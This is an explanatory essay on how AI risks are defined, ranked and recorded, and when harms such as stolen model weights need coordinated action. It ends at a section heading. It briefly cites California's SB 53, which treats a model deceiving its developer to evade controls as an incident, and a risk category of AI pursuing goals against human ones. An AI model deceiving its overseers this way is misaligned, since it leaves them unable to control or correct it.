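# Deciding which AI harms need a coordinated response: risk taxonomies, rankings and registers

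## Risks, taxonomies, registers and rankings

Prioritising AI risks means deciding which possible harms from artificial intelligence should get attention and money first. This is necessary because far more harms have been listed than anyone can act on. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) starts from 1,725 documented risks in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a public database compiled from 74 frameworks. A health ministry or a bank would run out of staff and budget long before it had worked through them all.

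The strength of the evidence also varies across the risks on these lists. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, covers some risks that already cause documented harm and others that remain uncertain but could be severe. Policymakers who act early on an uncertain risk may lock in a measure that does not work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to harm.

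Someone then has to address the harm, but with AI several parties usually could, and each can wait for the others to act. When a hospital's chatbot gives dangerous advice, the hospital could switch it off, the software firm that adapted it could add a filter, the company that trained the underlying model could correct it, and a regulator could forbid that use.

### Harm, hazard, risk and incident

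That chatbot can illustrate the basic terms. Suppose a mother asks it how much paracetamol to give a feverish two-year-old, and it replies with an adult dose. The example is invented, but AI systems do give misleading medical advice. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary of the expert assessment, lists this among their current faults.

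**Harm** is damage that has happened to people, property, institutions or the environment. If the child takes the dose and suffers liver damage, that is harm. Some harms are easy to count, such as deaths or money lost. Others are not, and the OECD's *Name it to tame it* gives psychological and reputational harm as examples. (The OECD, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, is a club of mostly rich countries that drafts a good deal of the shared language in this field.)

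**Hazard** has two meanings, neither of which requires that anyone has been harmed. ISO, the international standards organisation, defines a hazard in its vocabulary *Risk management* (2021) as a "source of potential harm". Here that would be the chatbot's tendency to mix up adult and child doses, which exists before any parent has typed a question. Perset and Aranda (2024), in the OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, define an AI hazard as an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to harm, and they expressly include near misses. If the mother reads the answer out to a pharmacist, who stops her in time, that is a hazard in the OECD's sense. They add in their notes that hazards can also lie in a system's design, its training and the setting in which people use it, so in practice the OECD's term covers most of what ISO means.

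**Risk** is a harm that may happen, described by how likely it is and how bad it would be. The same hazard can carry different risks in different settings. A chatbot that confuses doses is a small risk in a hospital where a pharmacist reads every reply before it goes out, and a large one on a public website that answers thousands of parents directly. ISO defines risk more broadly, as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which includes good effects as well as bad ones. People who write about AI risk nearly always mean the bad ones.

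An **incident** is the event in which a risk turns into harm: the chatbot gives the adult dose, the mother follows it, the child falls ill. This is the word on which usage differs most, and the trouble is again with near misses. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, compare the main definitions:

- The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported cases, accepts any "alleged harm or near harm event", so the mother's narrow escape at the pharmacy would count.
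- The OECD counts only actual harm. The narrow escape is a hazard, and readers of the OECD's public monitor can filter for incidents, hazards or both, as *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) notes.
- The European Union's AI Act has the narrower term "serious incident", which requires a death, serious harm to health, or comparable damage to infrastructure, rights, property or the environment.
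- California's SB 53, a law on the most powerful models, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three involve realised harm. The fourth needs no victim at all: a model deceives its own developer to get round controls, outside a test, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

If the child died, the case would meet the European definition but fit none of the four Californian categories. Such differences matter because a legal definition determines what a company has to report. The OECD makes the clearest distinction for general use, classing an event that causes actual harm as an incident and a near miss as a hazard.

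Even with that settled, incidents are hard to count. If the chatbot tells 400 families the same wrong dose, that could be one incident or 400. Sidhu and colleagues list this among the unsolved problems. Perset and Aranda partly address it by letting a series of small incidents count as a serious one, which suits software because a flaw recurs wherever the software runs.

### Taxonomy, ranking, register and response plan

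Once people have identified some risks they write them down, and the resulting documents go by names that are easy to mix up.

A **taxonomy** sorts risks into categories. Saeri and colleagues used one with 24 categories, in which the dosing error fits "false or misleading information" (3.1) and arguably also "overreliance and unsafe use" (5.1). The numbers identify the categories and don't indicate which risk is bigger. Some other taxonomies sort by cause and would put the error under technical failure, while others sort by the damage done and would put it under physical health. Sidhu and colleagues see no great problem in this, because one database can include several taxonomies, each useful for answering different questions. Competing legal definitions of an incident do create friction, because legal duties depend on them.

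A **ranking** puts risks in order by some criterion. Two rankings can differ and both be right if they use different criteria. Wrong medical advice may well rank above an AI-designed pathogen by the number of people likely to be hurt next year, but the pathogen ranks first by the worst thing that could happen. A ranking can also be much shorter than the list it came from. For example, US federal agencies keep a risk profile, "a prioritized inventory of the most significant risks", which deliberately leaves out the rest.

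A **register** is the list that somebody maintains. ISO calls it a "record of information about identified risks", which undersells it. What distinguishes a register from a mere catalogue is that each risk has an owner, and that someone comes back to the entry later. The usual fields appear in NIST's *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management* (2025), a guide that the US standards institute wrote for computer security, though its template carries over to AI without much trouble. A hospital's entry for the dosing error might look like this (the details are invented):

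| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Description | The website chatbot, which draws on a general medical model, gives a parent an adult dose for a small child. The parent follows it and the child suffers liver damage. |
| Likelihood | Medium: about once in the coming year |
| Severity | High: serious injury or death of one patient |
| Owner | Chief pharmacist |
| Measures | Block all replies about doses for children under 12 and show the pharmacy's telephone number instead. A pharmacist reads 200 conversations a week. |
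| Review date | 1 March 2027, or within two days of any wrong dose |

The description is long because NIST recommends writing each risk as a scenario that includes the source of the problem, the conditions that allow it to cause harm, what it affects and the result. A shorter label such as "medical misinformation" would be too vague for anyone to estimate its likelihood or say who is responsible for preventing it. The likelihood and severity ratings come from scales, and choosing a scale is a separate topic.

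A **response plan** sets out what people will do. ISO's nearest term is "risk management plan", which typically covers procedures, responsibilities, and the order and timing of the work. The "measures" line in the register summarises a plan that would fill several pages. That plan might require the web team to take the chatbot offline within an hour of a confirmed wrong dose, the pharmacist to telephone the family, and the hospital's lawyers to notify the software supplier the same day.

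NIST's template includes part of each of these documents, which helps explain why people confuse them. One column holds the risk's category, which comes from a taxonomy, another holds its priority, which is a ranking, and a third holds a short description of the response. An organisation can still have any one of these documents without the others, and plenty of published work on AI risk consists of a taxonomy alone.

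ISO defines a risk owner as someone with both "the accountability and authority" to manage the risk. The chief pharmacist has authority over the hospital's website, but not over the underlying model, which its developer may change overnight, or over the other hospitals that run the same software with the same flaw. NIST's template has no column for outside parties whose help the owner needs. Their names and contracts can go into a separate "risk detail record", where NIST also puts the date of the next assessment. The missing column hardly matters for a leaking roof, but when a risk starts in one company's model and reaches patients through dozens of other organisations, naming a single owner can give the false impression that the risk is being managed.

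### The seven types of actor

To say who those outside parties are, one needs a list of the roles. Saeri and colleagues asked their experts about seven, which they adapted from American and Australian government standards. In the chatbot case they would be:

- **General-purpose AI developer**: builds models that serve many tasks and on which others build products. Example: Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models.
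- **Specialised AI developer**: builds a system for one industry or purpose. Example: the health-software firm that turns a general model into a chatbot for patients.
- **Deployer**: puts an AI system to use in its own work or in a service it offers. Example: the hospital.
- **Infrastructure provider**: supplies computing power, cloud services or data. Example: Amazon Web Services, which rents out computers.
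- **Governance actor**: writes or enforces laws, standards or guidelines. Example: the European Commission.
- **User**: relies on the system without changing it much. Example: the mother.
- **Affected stakeholder**: feels the consequences of what the system does without necessarily using it. Example: the child.

The last two are easy to confuse. One expert in the study illustrated the difference with a bank that uses AI to decide on loans, where the bank, not the rejected applicant, is the user. A user can double-check an answer or stop using the product. The child in the example can do neither, and an applicant may never learn that software was involved.

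One company can hold several of these roles. Google, for example, trains general-purpose models, rents out computing power and puts its models into its own products. Some of the categories are also broad. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that "infrastructure provider" covers both firms that supply computers and firms that supply data, although their experts recognised that the two have different responsibilities.

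### Three questions to ask of any risk

In these terms, a decision about any entry on the long list depends on how bad the harm is, who should act, and whether they must act together, each adjusting what it does to what the others do.

Most of the existing work concerns the first two questions. Saeri and colleagues asked experts to judge how severe each risk is, which actors and industries it would hurt most, and who is responsible for dealing with it, but not whether it needs joint action. They discuss joint action only when interpreting the results. The study's website, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that some cross-border risks may need international coordination, because one country's rules on dangerous capabilities do not fully protect anyone if other countries have none. This is a reasonable inference by the researchers, but it does not follow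 from the severity scores. Peter Slattery, a co-author, was clearly interested in the third question. He told Burnham, in *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, that a key aim was to work out "who needs to do what differently, and in what sort of coordination".

The need for coordination depends on whether one actor's precautions still work when the others take none. This is separate from severity, which measures how much damage an event would do. A flaw that could kill hundreds of patients may be confined to one hospital's system, which the hospital can switch off by itself, while a scam that costs each victim fifty dollars may continue until banks, telephone companies and police forces in several countries act together.

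## When a harm needs several actors to act together

The case for a coordinated response to an AI harm depends on three claims:

1. The harm falls largely on people other than those who could prevent it.
2. No single actor can prevent it alone, or none will pay to.
3. Joint action would cut the harm by more than it costs.

A coordinated response is justified only when all three conditions hold. A company that suffers all the harm from its own mistakes already has a reason to prevent them, and a harm that one regulator can stop does not require coordination.

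Four hypothetical cases are useful tests because they differ in size, speed and reach. In the first, a recruiter's software marks down women's applications. In the second, thieves copy the weights of a powerful model, which are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. In the third, an attacker uses AI to break into the controls of a town's water utility. In the fourth, a few AI companies gain a growing share of the economy's income and bargaining power over about a decade.

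### Who bears the harm

A harm that falls on people outside a transaction is an externality. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of fake sexual images of real people, where the victims suffer the psychological and social harm and the company whose system made the images does not. Companies have even less reason to spend on prevention when a harm is spread over many people, appears years later or is hard to trace.

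An externality alone does not require coordination, though, because one government can pass a liability rule that makes the company pay its victims. The company then has the same reason to prevent the harm as if it had suffered it. This looks workable now for some AI harms. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) sorts risks by how complex they are and how quickly someone must respond. Private insurance works well for simple risks, where victims are easy to identify and losses are easy to measure, and major insurers are already piloting policies for losses from chatbots' false statements. Insurance can also pay a victim before anyone has settled which company in a long chain was at fault. The hospital chatbot's wrong dose is probably one of these simple risks.

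Liability becomes slow and uncertain once a case crosses a border. Tran describes an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI, an American company, after ChatGPT falsely implicated him in a foreign bribery scandal. The claim did not go ahead, but it raised the questions of which country's courts would hear such a case and under whose law. Tran also describes a Southeast Asian firm that builds a medical chatbot on one of Meta's Llama models. A local court has jurisdiction over the firm, but it is unsettled whether Meta would owe anything if the chatbot gave bad advice.

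The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it is unclear whether existing liability law suits general-purpose AI, even within one country. Outsiders seldom see how a company managed its risks, and the developer, the firm that built the application, the deployer and the user may all share responsibility. Legislators can partly fix these problems. For example, some reforms let a court presume that an AI system was defective unless the company proves otherwise, although the European Union never adopted its proposed AI Liability Directive.

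So the liability objection holds for the many entries on any long list of AI risks that have a known victim, a company that can afford to pay and a court that can make it do so. It fails where the damage would exceed everything the company owns, or where the careless party is in another country.

### Whether one actor is enough

Some actors cannot prevent a harm, while others could but won't accept the disadvantage of doing so. A small water utility cannot stop attackers from using a foreign AI model. A leading developer could spend another three months testing its next release but might lose customers to a less cautious rival. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the same pressure on governments, which may hesitate to slow their own industry if they think other countries will not take comparable measures.

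A sceptic can answer that one strong actor is often enough. When many products depend on the same few models, a developer can in principle fix every product built on its model by fixing the model itself, though fixes after release disrupt those products. A large country can also set rules that others later copy. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes this case for the United States. It does not dispute that diplomacy is prudent, but argues that the politics of the time do not favour ambitious global schemes and that American effort is better spent on domestic arrangements that other countries could adopt. Opportunities for an international deal may be brief, and a country with a working system at home is best placed to use them.

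This is persuasive as advice about what to do first, but weaker as an argument that one country's rules suffice. American developers produced 64.5% of the world's notable models in 2024 and Chinese developers 24.2%, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Even flawless American rules would have left out about a third of those models if no other country had copied them. For some harms, covering two thirds of models gives two thirds of the protection, but for others it gives very little.

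### Whether joint action is worth its price

Joint action is often slow. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) examines how long earlier international agreements took. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs, whereas the trade round that began in 1986 had 125 parties and took 91 months to reach a 38% cut. AI models improve noticeably from month to month, so an agreement that took this long would govern systems no longer in use.

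Wide membership also tends to weaken an agreement's terms. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change left out most binding duties so that the United States could join without a Senate vote, but the United States later withdrew anyway. Cihon and colleagues call this the dilemma of breadth against depth. A strict agreement loses members, and those who stay out can free ride, enjoying its benefits without taking on its duties.

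Shared rules may also favour large incumbents, which can afford the paperwork and have staff to send to the committees. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of common technical standards for AI, concedes that such standards may entrench market concentration and shut out small firms and firms from poorer countries. It recommends open standards that are cheap to implement, with free reference software. This would make compliance paperwork cheaper but would do little to ease the burden of a rule that requires months of expensive testing. Cihon and colleagues add that a central body gives lobbyists a single target. If there are many small bodies instead, only powerful actors can send people to all of them.

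These are serious drawbacks, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists others, including that countries give up some sovereignty and try out fewer kinds of rules. But acting separately has serious drawbacks too. From 1987, the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, encouraged manufacturers to switch to hydrofluorocarbons, which do not deplete ozone but are potent greenhouse gases. Separate bodies were responsible for ozone and climate, and almost three decades passed before an amendment addressed the conflict between the two goals.

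Most of the bad examples are global treaties, the kind of joint action that takes the most time and effort. Five companies would not need 91 months to agree to warn each other about break-ins. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the parties also don't need identical rules, as long as someone attends to the gaps between those rules. The time and effort required therefore depend largely on how many parties must join and whether they have a reason to cheat after joining.

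### Two developers, two games

Game theory can describe cheating precisely. Suppose two developers, A and B, each decide whether to be careful or careless with a new model, without knowing the other's choice. In each cell, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B is careful | B is careless |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A is careless** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, if B is careful, A gets 3 by being careful and 4 by being careless. If B is careless, A gets 1 by being careful and 2 by being careless. Either way, A gains 1 by being careless, and the same is true of B. Both end up with 2, although both would have had 3 if both had been careful.

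Trust doesn't solve this problem, because A would do better by being careless even if A were certain that B would be careful, and B knows this. The payoffs have to change, and a fine of 1.5 on any careless developer would change them enough. A careless developer's payoff would fall from 4 to 2.5 against a careful rival and from 2 to 0.5 against a careless one, so care would be the better choice in both cases. Any fine above 1 would work if an authority could detect carelessness and collect from both developers. Countries have no such authority above them. The economist Barrett (1999) writes that in a dilemma the players face only once, "decentralization is fatal to the collective good".

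The two developers are more likely to take care if they expect to face the same choice many times, because each can threaten to respond to the other's first lapse by being careless in every later round. A lapse then gains a developer 1 once and loses it 1 in each later round, so neither gains by lapsing if the chance of another round is always at least one half. However, each developer must be able to see what the other did, and there may be no next round after a catastrophic release.

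If the 4 is changed to a 2, a lone careless developer no longer profits, perhaps because its customers leave or because an accident at either company would ruin the reputation of both.

| | B is careful | B is careless |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **A is careless** | 2, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B is careful, A now prefers care, by 3 to 2. If B is careless, A still prefers carelessness, by 2 to 1. Each does best by matching the other, so they can settle at either 3 each or 2 each, and in both cases neither gains by switching alone. Game theorists call this an assurance game, a type of coordination game. If A thinks B will be careful with probability p, care gives A an expected 3p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 2p, while carelessness gives 2 whatever B does. A should therefore be careful whenever p is above one half.

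A and B each need enough confidence in the other to raise p above one half, and neither has to punish the other. Published test results or inspections could provide that confidence. Experiments with human players support this. According to *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change*, cooperation in coordination games is likely, especially when players can talk and observe each other.

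That paper also reports a less encouraging result from Barrett and Dannenberg, whose game had a threshold beyond which catastrophe struck. When players knew where the threshold was, they had a reason to stay below it together, but uncertainty about its position turned the game back into a prisoner's dilemma. The threshold for AI is uncertain too, since nobody knows how much carelessness would lead to catastrophe.

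Governments can sometimes turn the dilemma into the assurance game. Subtracting 2 from the payoff of a lone careless developer lowers it from 4 to 2, and trade sanctions can do the same to a country's payoff. Under the Montreal Protocol, once enough countries had signed, they restricted trade with those that had not, so staying out became more expensive as more joined. The Kyoto Protocol put limits on only the 38 wealthiest countries, and more than 150 others could benefit from those limits without having their own. Barrett's *Why cooperate?* (2007), a book on how countries supply goods that benefit all of them, draws this contrast. Anomaly's review of the book, also titled *Why Cooperate?* (2009), finds the account plausible but incomplete. Manufacturers had cheap substitutes for the chemicals that destroy ozone, whereas replacing fossil fuels was costly. Sanctions work best when compliance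 is already cheap, and developers and their critics would disagree about whether caution in AI is cheap.

### Weakest links, best shots and sums

Where do such payoffs come from? A large part of the answer is the way in which separate efforts combine. Economists had usually assumed that they simply add up. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that this is only one possibility. If x₁, x₂ and so on are the efforts of the members of a group, the amount that everyone enjoys may be:

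- **the sum**, x₁ + x₂ + …, as with cuts in greenhouse gases, where each tonne counts the same whoever saves it;
- **the minimum**, min(x₁, x₂, …), which makes it a weakest-link good. The world is rid of polio only when the last country is;
- **the maximum**, max(x₁, x₂, …), which makes it a best-shot good. If one country builds a system that can deflect an asteroid, a second system adds little.

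The asteroid, polio and climate examples are from Barrett, who arranges shared goods by how many countries must cooperate to supply them. Barrett's book also has chapters on mutual restraint, where countries agree on what not to do, and on common standards, where they agree to do something the same way.

The two games above match two of these rules exactly. Both developers start with a payoff of 2. If care lowers a developer's own payoff by 3 but gives each of the two a benefit of 2, and these benefits add up, then two careful developers get 2 + 4 − 3 = 3 each. A lone careful developer gets 2 + 2 − 3 = 1 and its careless rival gets 2 + 2 = 4, which makes this the prisoner's dilemma. If care instead lowers a developer's own payoff by 1 and gives each a benefit of 2 only when both are careful, the payoffs are 3 each for joint care, 1 for lone care and 2 for anyone careless, which is the assurance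 game. In a pure weakest-link problem, then, a careless developer loses the benefit too, so it has little to gain from being careless.

A best-shot good produces a third pattern. Suppose taking care lowers a developer's payoff by 1, and one careful developer is enough to give both a benefit of 2. The careful one ends up with 3 and the idle one with 4. Each would rather do the work than see it left undone, but would most like the other to do it. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested these predictions on people who contributed in turn. As the theory implies, free riding was least common under the weakest-link rule, where everybody must contribute, and most common under the best-shot rule.

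With model theft, one careless developer can undo the work of the rest. If five developers have similar models, and each has an independent 5% chance of having its weights stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft is about 23% (1 − 0.95⁵). Since the models are similar, one theft gives the thieves most of what they want.

| Security measures | Chance of at least one theft in a year |
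|---|---|
| All five stay at 5% | about 23% |
| One cuts its chance to 0.1%, four stay at 5% | about 19% |
| Four cut to 1%, one stays at 5% | about 9% |
| All five cut to 1% | about 5% |

One developer can make itself fifty times safer and barely change the outcome for everyone else. A modest improvement at all five achieves far more, and a single holdout then nearly doubles the remaining risk. (Strictly, this is a close relative of Hirshleifer's minimum rule. Under the pure rule thieves would always go for the easiest target, and one company's improvement would achieve nothing at all.)

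The calculation assumes that a theft at one developer does not change the chance of a theft at another, which may not be true in practice. If all five rent computers from the same supplier, one flaw there could expose them all at once. In the extreme case, where either all five lose their weights or none does, the chance of at least one theft is 5%, and no single developer can lower it by improving its own security. Thieves may also respond to better security at one developer by targeting another. The developer that cut its chance to 0.1% would then shift some of its risk to the other four, and the chance of at least one theft would fall by even less than the calculated drop from 23% to 19%.

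Suppose that one or more thefts in a year would cost the world $1 billion, that a robbed developer would bear $100 million of this, and that cutting a developer's annual risk of theft from 5% to 1% costs $10 million a year. (These figures are invented.) The better security would save each developer an expected $4 million a year (4% of $100 million), so none would buy it. The five developers would not agree to buy it together either, because each would still be worse off. Yet if all five bought it, they would spend $50 million a year in total and the world would avoid about $177 million in expected losses.

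Security here is close to a weakest-link good, but trust between the developers cannot solve the problem, because most of the people who would gain have no part in the developers' decisions and need someone to act for them. A liability rule that charged a robbed developer the full $1 billion would raise its saving from better security from $4 million to $40 million, and the developer would buy the security at once. If one government has jurisdiction over all five developers, and they can pay, no international agreement is necessary. If two of them are abroad and each still has a 5% chance of being robbed, governments need to cooperate, because the chance of a theft is still about 12%, more than twice what it would be if all five improved their security.

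### Which issues states should handle together

Asking when governments need each other is the purpose of a framework by Dennis, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?*. They start from the view that international cooperation is complex and costly and that many AI issues can do without it. They then identify four factors that give states a reason to cooperate:

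- **Cross-border externalities**: people in one country suffer from what developers or users do in another.
- **Regulatory arbitrage**: a company moves, or moves part of its work, to a country with looser rules.
- **Uneven governance capacity**: some governments lack the staff or expertise to oversee AI, which leaves gaps that affect others.
- **Interoperability**: national standards that do not fit together split the market or weaken safety measures. *Position* gives the case of a system that counts as low risk in one country and high risk in another, so that its maker must pay for two assessments.

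Dennis and colleagues judged how far these factors favour an international approach in each of nine policy areas, which cover data, computing power and models.

| Policy area | What it involves | Benefit of an international approach |
|---|---|---|
| Compute-provider oversight | Rules for firms that rent out computing power | Strong |
| Content provenance | Ways to tell where an image, text or recording came from | Strong |
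| Model evaluations | Tests of what a model can do and how it behaves | Strong |
| Incident monitoring | Collecting and comparing reports of things that went wrong | Strong |
| Risk management protocols | Procedures that developers follow to find and reduce risks | Strong |
| Data privacy | Protection of personal information | Lower or mixed |
| Data provenance | Records of where training data came from | Lower or mixed |
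| Chip distribution | Control over who can obtain AI chips | Lower or mixed |
| Bias mitigation | Measures against unfair treatment of groups | Lower or mixed |

The factors help explain the strong results. A customer whom one cloud company turns away can rent computers in another country and so avoid the first country's oversight. A label that identifies AI-made images is of little use if foreign websites cannot read it. Each country's incident reports cover only the failures at home, so a pattern may become visible only when several countries compare their reports.

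Chip distribution is more surprising, given how much governments argue about it. This is probably because the supply chain for advanced chips runs through few countries, so a small group can control much of it without a wide agreement. For bias, countries can reach similar ends by different means. The Bennett School's *AIxGeo Plural Pragmatism Report* (2026) observes that the European Union relies on legal compliance while the Southeast Asian countries of ASEAN use voluntary standards and notices to users, and it concludes that systems can work across borders without a single regulatory model. Each method can therefore work alongside the other, though the two may not protect people equally well.

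The Centre for Future Generations' *What should be internationalised in AI Governance?*, a summary by one of the paper's publishers, recommends handling the four weaker areas nationally or with less internationalisation. *AI Governance Day*, from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, gives a different list, which includes data privacy and cross-border data flows among the candidates for international regulation. The disagreement seems to be partly about scope, since a country can decide by itself how a local clinic stores records but not what happens to them on a foreign server.

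The framework deals only with cooperation between states, so it does not cover five developers in the same city who need to coordinate. None of its four factors measures how bad a harm would be, so a strong result does not show that an issue is urgent.

### The four harms

A ranking by size would be a poor guide to which of the four test harms need joint action.

| Harm | Can one actor stop it? | How efforts combine | Who has to act together |
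|---|---|---|---|
| Biased hiring tool | Yes: the vendor, or a regulator where people use it | Each fix works by itself | Usually nobody |
| Stolen model weights | No | Close to weakest link | Developers of comparable models and the governments that can bind them |
| Attack on a water utility | Partly: the utility can secure its own controls | Best shot for finding flaws and issuing warnings | The utility, the AI developer and public agencies, mainly during an attack |
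| Concentration of economic power | Only a government with authority over the largest companies | Roughly a sum | Competition authorities in several large economies |

The **biased hiring tool** hurts people who had no say in choosing it, so the first of the three claims holds. The second fails because the vendor can correct the software, an employer can stop using it, and a regulator can demand the records and forbid its use. If the tool screens ten million applicants instead of ten thousand, the damage may be a thousand times greater, but the same regulator can stop it with the same order. Regulators in different countries might benefit from sharing their methods for detecting bias, but each can protect its own applicants even if the others do nothing. This fits the modest result that Dennis and colleagues give for bias mitigation.

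**Stolen weights** are the opposite case. If each developer has a 5% yearly chance of theft, adding a sixth raises the yearly chance of at least one theft from about 23% to 26%, without making a theft any worse. It also adds another party that has to agree. All three claims plausibly hold here, and the negotiations could be short because only a handful of companies train the most capable models. The argument depends on the weights being worth stealing. If a developer publishes an equally capable model for anyone to download, that developer becomes the weakest link without any theft, and thieves have little reason to break in anywhere.

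Before the **attack on the water utility**, most useful precautions are local. The utility can take its pump controls off the internet, which works whether or not the next town does the same. Finding flaws in the control software is a best-shot task, because one good team can publish a repair for every utility that uses it. The experiments on free riding suggest that utilities will wait for somebody else to pay for that team, so it makes sense for a national agency to fund it.

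Once an attack is under way, the utility needs help within hours. The AI developer may be able to close the attacker's account, and other utilities need a warning. Tran puts attacks on critical infrastructure among the complex risks that need a fast joint response, and notes that governments are also tempted to act alone in such events for security reasons. The EU Civil Protection Mechanism, which obliges member states to share resources quickly in an emergency, is one existing model. An emergency in a town of 20,000 people may involve more organisations than a harm that affects ten million job applicants.

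**Concentration of economic power** may be the largest of the four harms, and its case is the hardest to complete. The harm falls on workers, customers and smaller competitors, so the first claim holds. A government with authority over the leading companies could act alone, but it also collects their taxes and may see them as a national asset. *AI regulation* (Lancieri) points to this kind of strategy, in which countries and companies use regulation to protect their own interests. Smaller countries have more reason to act but less power. Each authority's efforts would add something, roughly as in the summed case, so each would be tempted to leave the expensive lawsuits to another.

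The third claim is the doubtful one, because joint action on other AI risks can make this harm worse. Strict common security rules might drive three of the five developers out of business. If only two remained, each with a 5% chance of a theft, the overall chance would fall from 23% to about 10% without any improvement in security, but those two would share the whole market.

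## How taxonomies of AI risk point to the actors who should respond

An entry on a list of AI risks is often just a label, such as "privacy risks", and readers tend to infer who should act from the heading above it. For example, they think of driving tests when a car crash is listed under "driver error", but of the manufacturer when the same crash is listed under "brake failure".

Taxonomies have sorted AI risks in at least five ways: by cause, by subject, by accountability, by whether someone misused a system or the system failed, and by how much is known about the risk. Each way makes some actors easier to overlook than others.

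### Sorting by cause

The MIT AI Risk Repository uses two taxonomies, one of which sorts risks by cause. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues explain in *The AI Risk Repository* (2026) that they built the database because writers on AI were using the same words for different problems. "Privacy", for instance, can refer to a model leaking its training data or a government watching its citizens.

In 2024 the team searched for documents that classify AI risks and found 17,288 records. Using software that learned which records were relevant, they screened 7,945 of them, read 91 documents in full and kept 43. They released the database the same year. Experts have since suggested another 122 documents, of which 31 qualified, and the journal *Patterns* published the study of all 74 in 2026. The team copied out the risks in each document, then revised two existing taxonomies until they fitted the material.

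The causal taxonomy classifies each risk by giving one answer to each of three questions. Slattery and colleagues could apply it to 1,480 of the 1,725 entries. Some of the others were too vague, and some did not describe a risk.

| Question | Answers, as a share of the entries |
|---|---|
| Who or what causes the harm? | An AI system 42%, a human 38%, both together or unclear 21% |
| Is it an expected result of pursuing some goal? | Yes 35%, no 35%, unclear about 30% |
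| When does it occur? | After deployment 62%, before deployment 13%, both or unclear 25% |

The hospital chatbot's wrong dose would be classified as caused by AI, unintentional and after deployment. Slattery and colleagues suggest that regulators could respond to human causes with training requirements and to AI causes with technical standards. Timing also helps identify who should respond, because before a model's release its developer is almost the only party that can act, while afterwards the hospital, the regulator and the mother can too.

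The label "caused by AI" doesn't identify anyone who could be fined or retrained. It leaves out somebody's decision to put the chatbot on a public website without blocking questions about doses. Slattery and colleagues accept that many risks come from the interaction between people and software, and that "before" and "after" deployment are hard to separate when developers keep updating models already in use.

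### Sorting by subject

The repository's other taxonomy has seven domains divided into 24 subdomains. Slattery and colleagues do not assign the domains to anybody, but most roughly match the work of existing bodies.

| Domain | Subdomains | Bodies likely to take an interest |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination; toxic content; unequal performance across groups | Equality bodies, employers |
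| 2. Privacy and security | Loss of privacy; security flaws in AI systems | Data-protection and cybersecurity agencies |
| 3. Misinformation | False or misleading information; loss of a shared reality | Media regulators, news organisations |
| 4. Malicious actors and misuse | Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale; cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm; fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | Police, security services, election authorities |
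| 5. Human-computer interaction | Overreliance and unsafe use; loss of human agency | Consumer-protection agencies, product designers |
| 6. Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Concentration of power; inequality and worse jobs; devaluation of human effort; competitive dynamics (racing at the expense of safety); governance failure; environmental harm | Competition authorities, labour and environment ministries |
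| 7. AI system safety, failures and limitations | AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones; dangerous capabilities; lack of capability or robustness; lack of transparency; AI welfare and rights; risks from interacting AI systems | Developers, AI safety institutes |

Grouping risks by subject makes it easy for government officials to send each entry to a department that knows the subject. The taxonomy is also a useful checklist, because the 74 source documents cover only 8 of the 24 subdomains on average, and an organisation that relies on just one document will probably miss most of the subdomains.

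However, sorting risks by subject can hide a shared origin. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes a hospital that uses an image-recognition model to diagnose skin cancer and a retailer that uses the same model to check returned goods. The hospital may harm patients because the model is less accurate on darker skin, while the retailer may lose money to fraudsters who have learned to fool it. The two problems belong in different domains and would go to different officials. The developer, not the hospital or the retailer, controlled how the model was trained, but neither domain's heading mentions the developer.

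*Unmitigated?* also reports a search of the public documents of 200 of the world's largest listed companies for any acknowledgement of the 24 risks, to test whether the actors a taxonomy points to take notice. Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged none. Companies in the roles that experts considered most responsible for a risk were no more likely to mention it than other companies. Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination but only 15% acknowledged the risk of AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones.

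However, companies were more likely to mention a risk if experts thought their own industry was vulnerable to it. This is consistent with companies paying more attention to harms they might suffer than to harms they might cause, which is another example of the externality problem. The evidence is limited because a company may manage a risk without publishing anything about it, and because the sample excludes several leading AI developers whose shares were not publicly traded.

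The repository's team calls it a "living database" and keeps adding to it. Between March and December 2025, the team considered 78 suggested documents and accepted nine. Additions since the original search have depended on experts' suggestions, and the team excluded documents in languages other than English. The repository is updated like a register, but its entries have no owners or scores, so a ministry that wants a working register would have to add those itself.

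### Sorting by accountability

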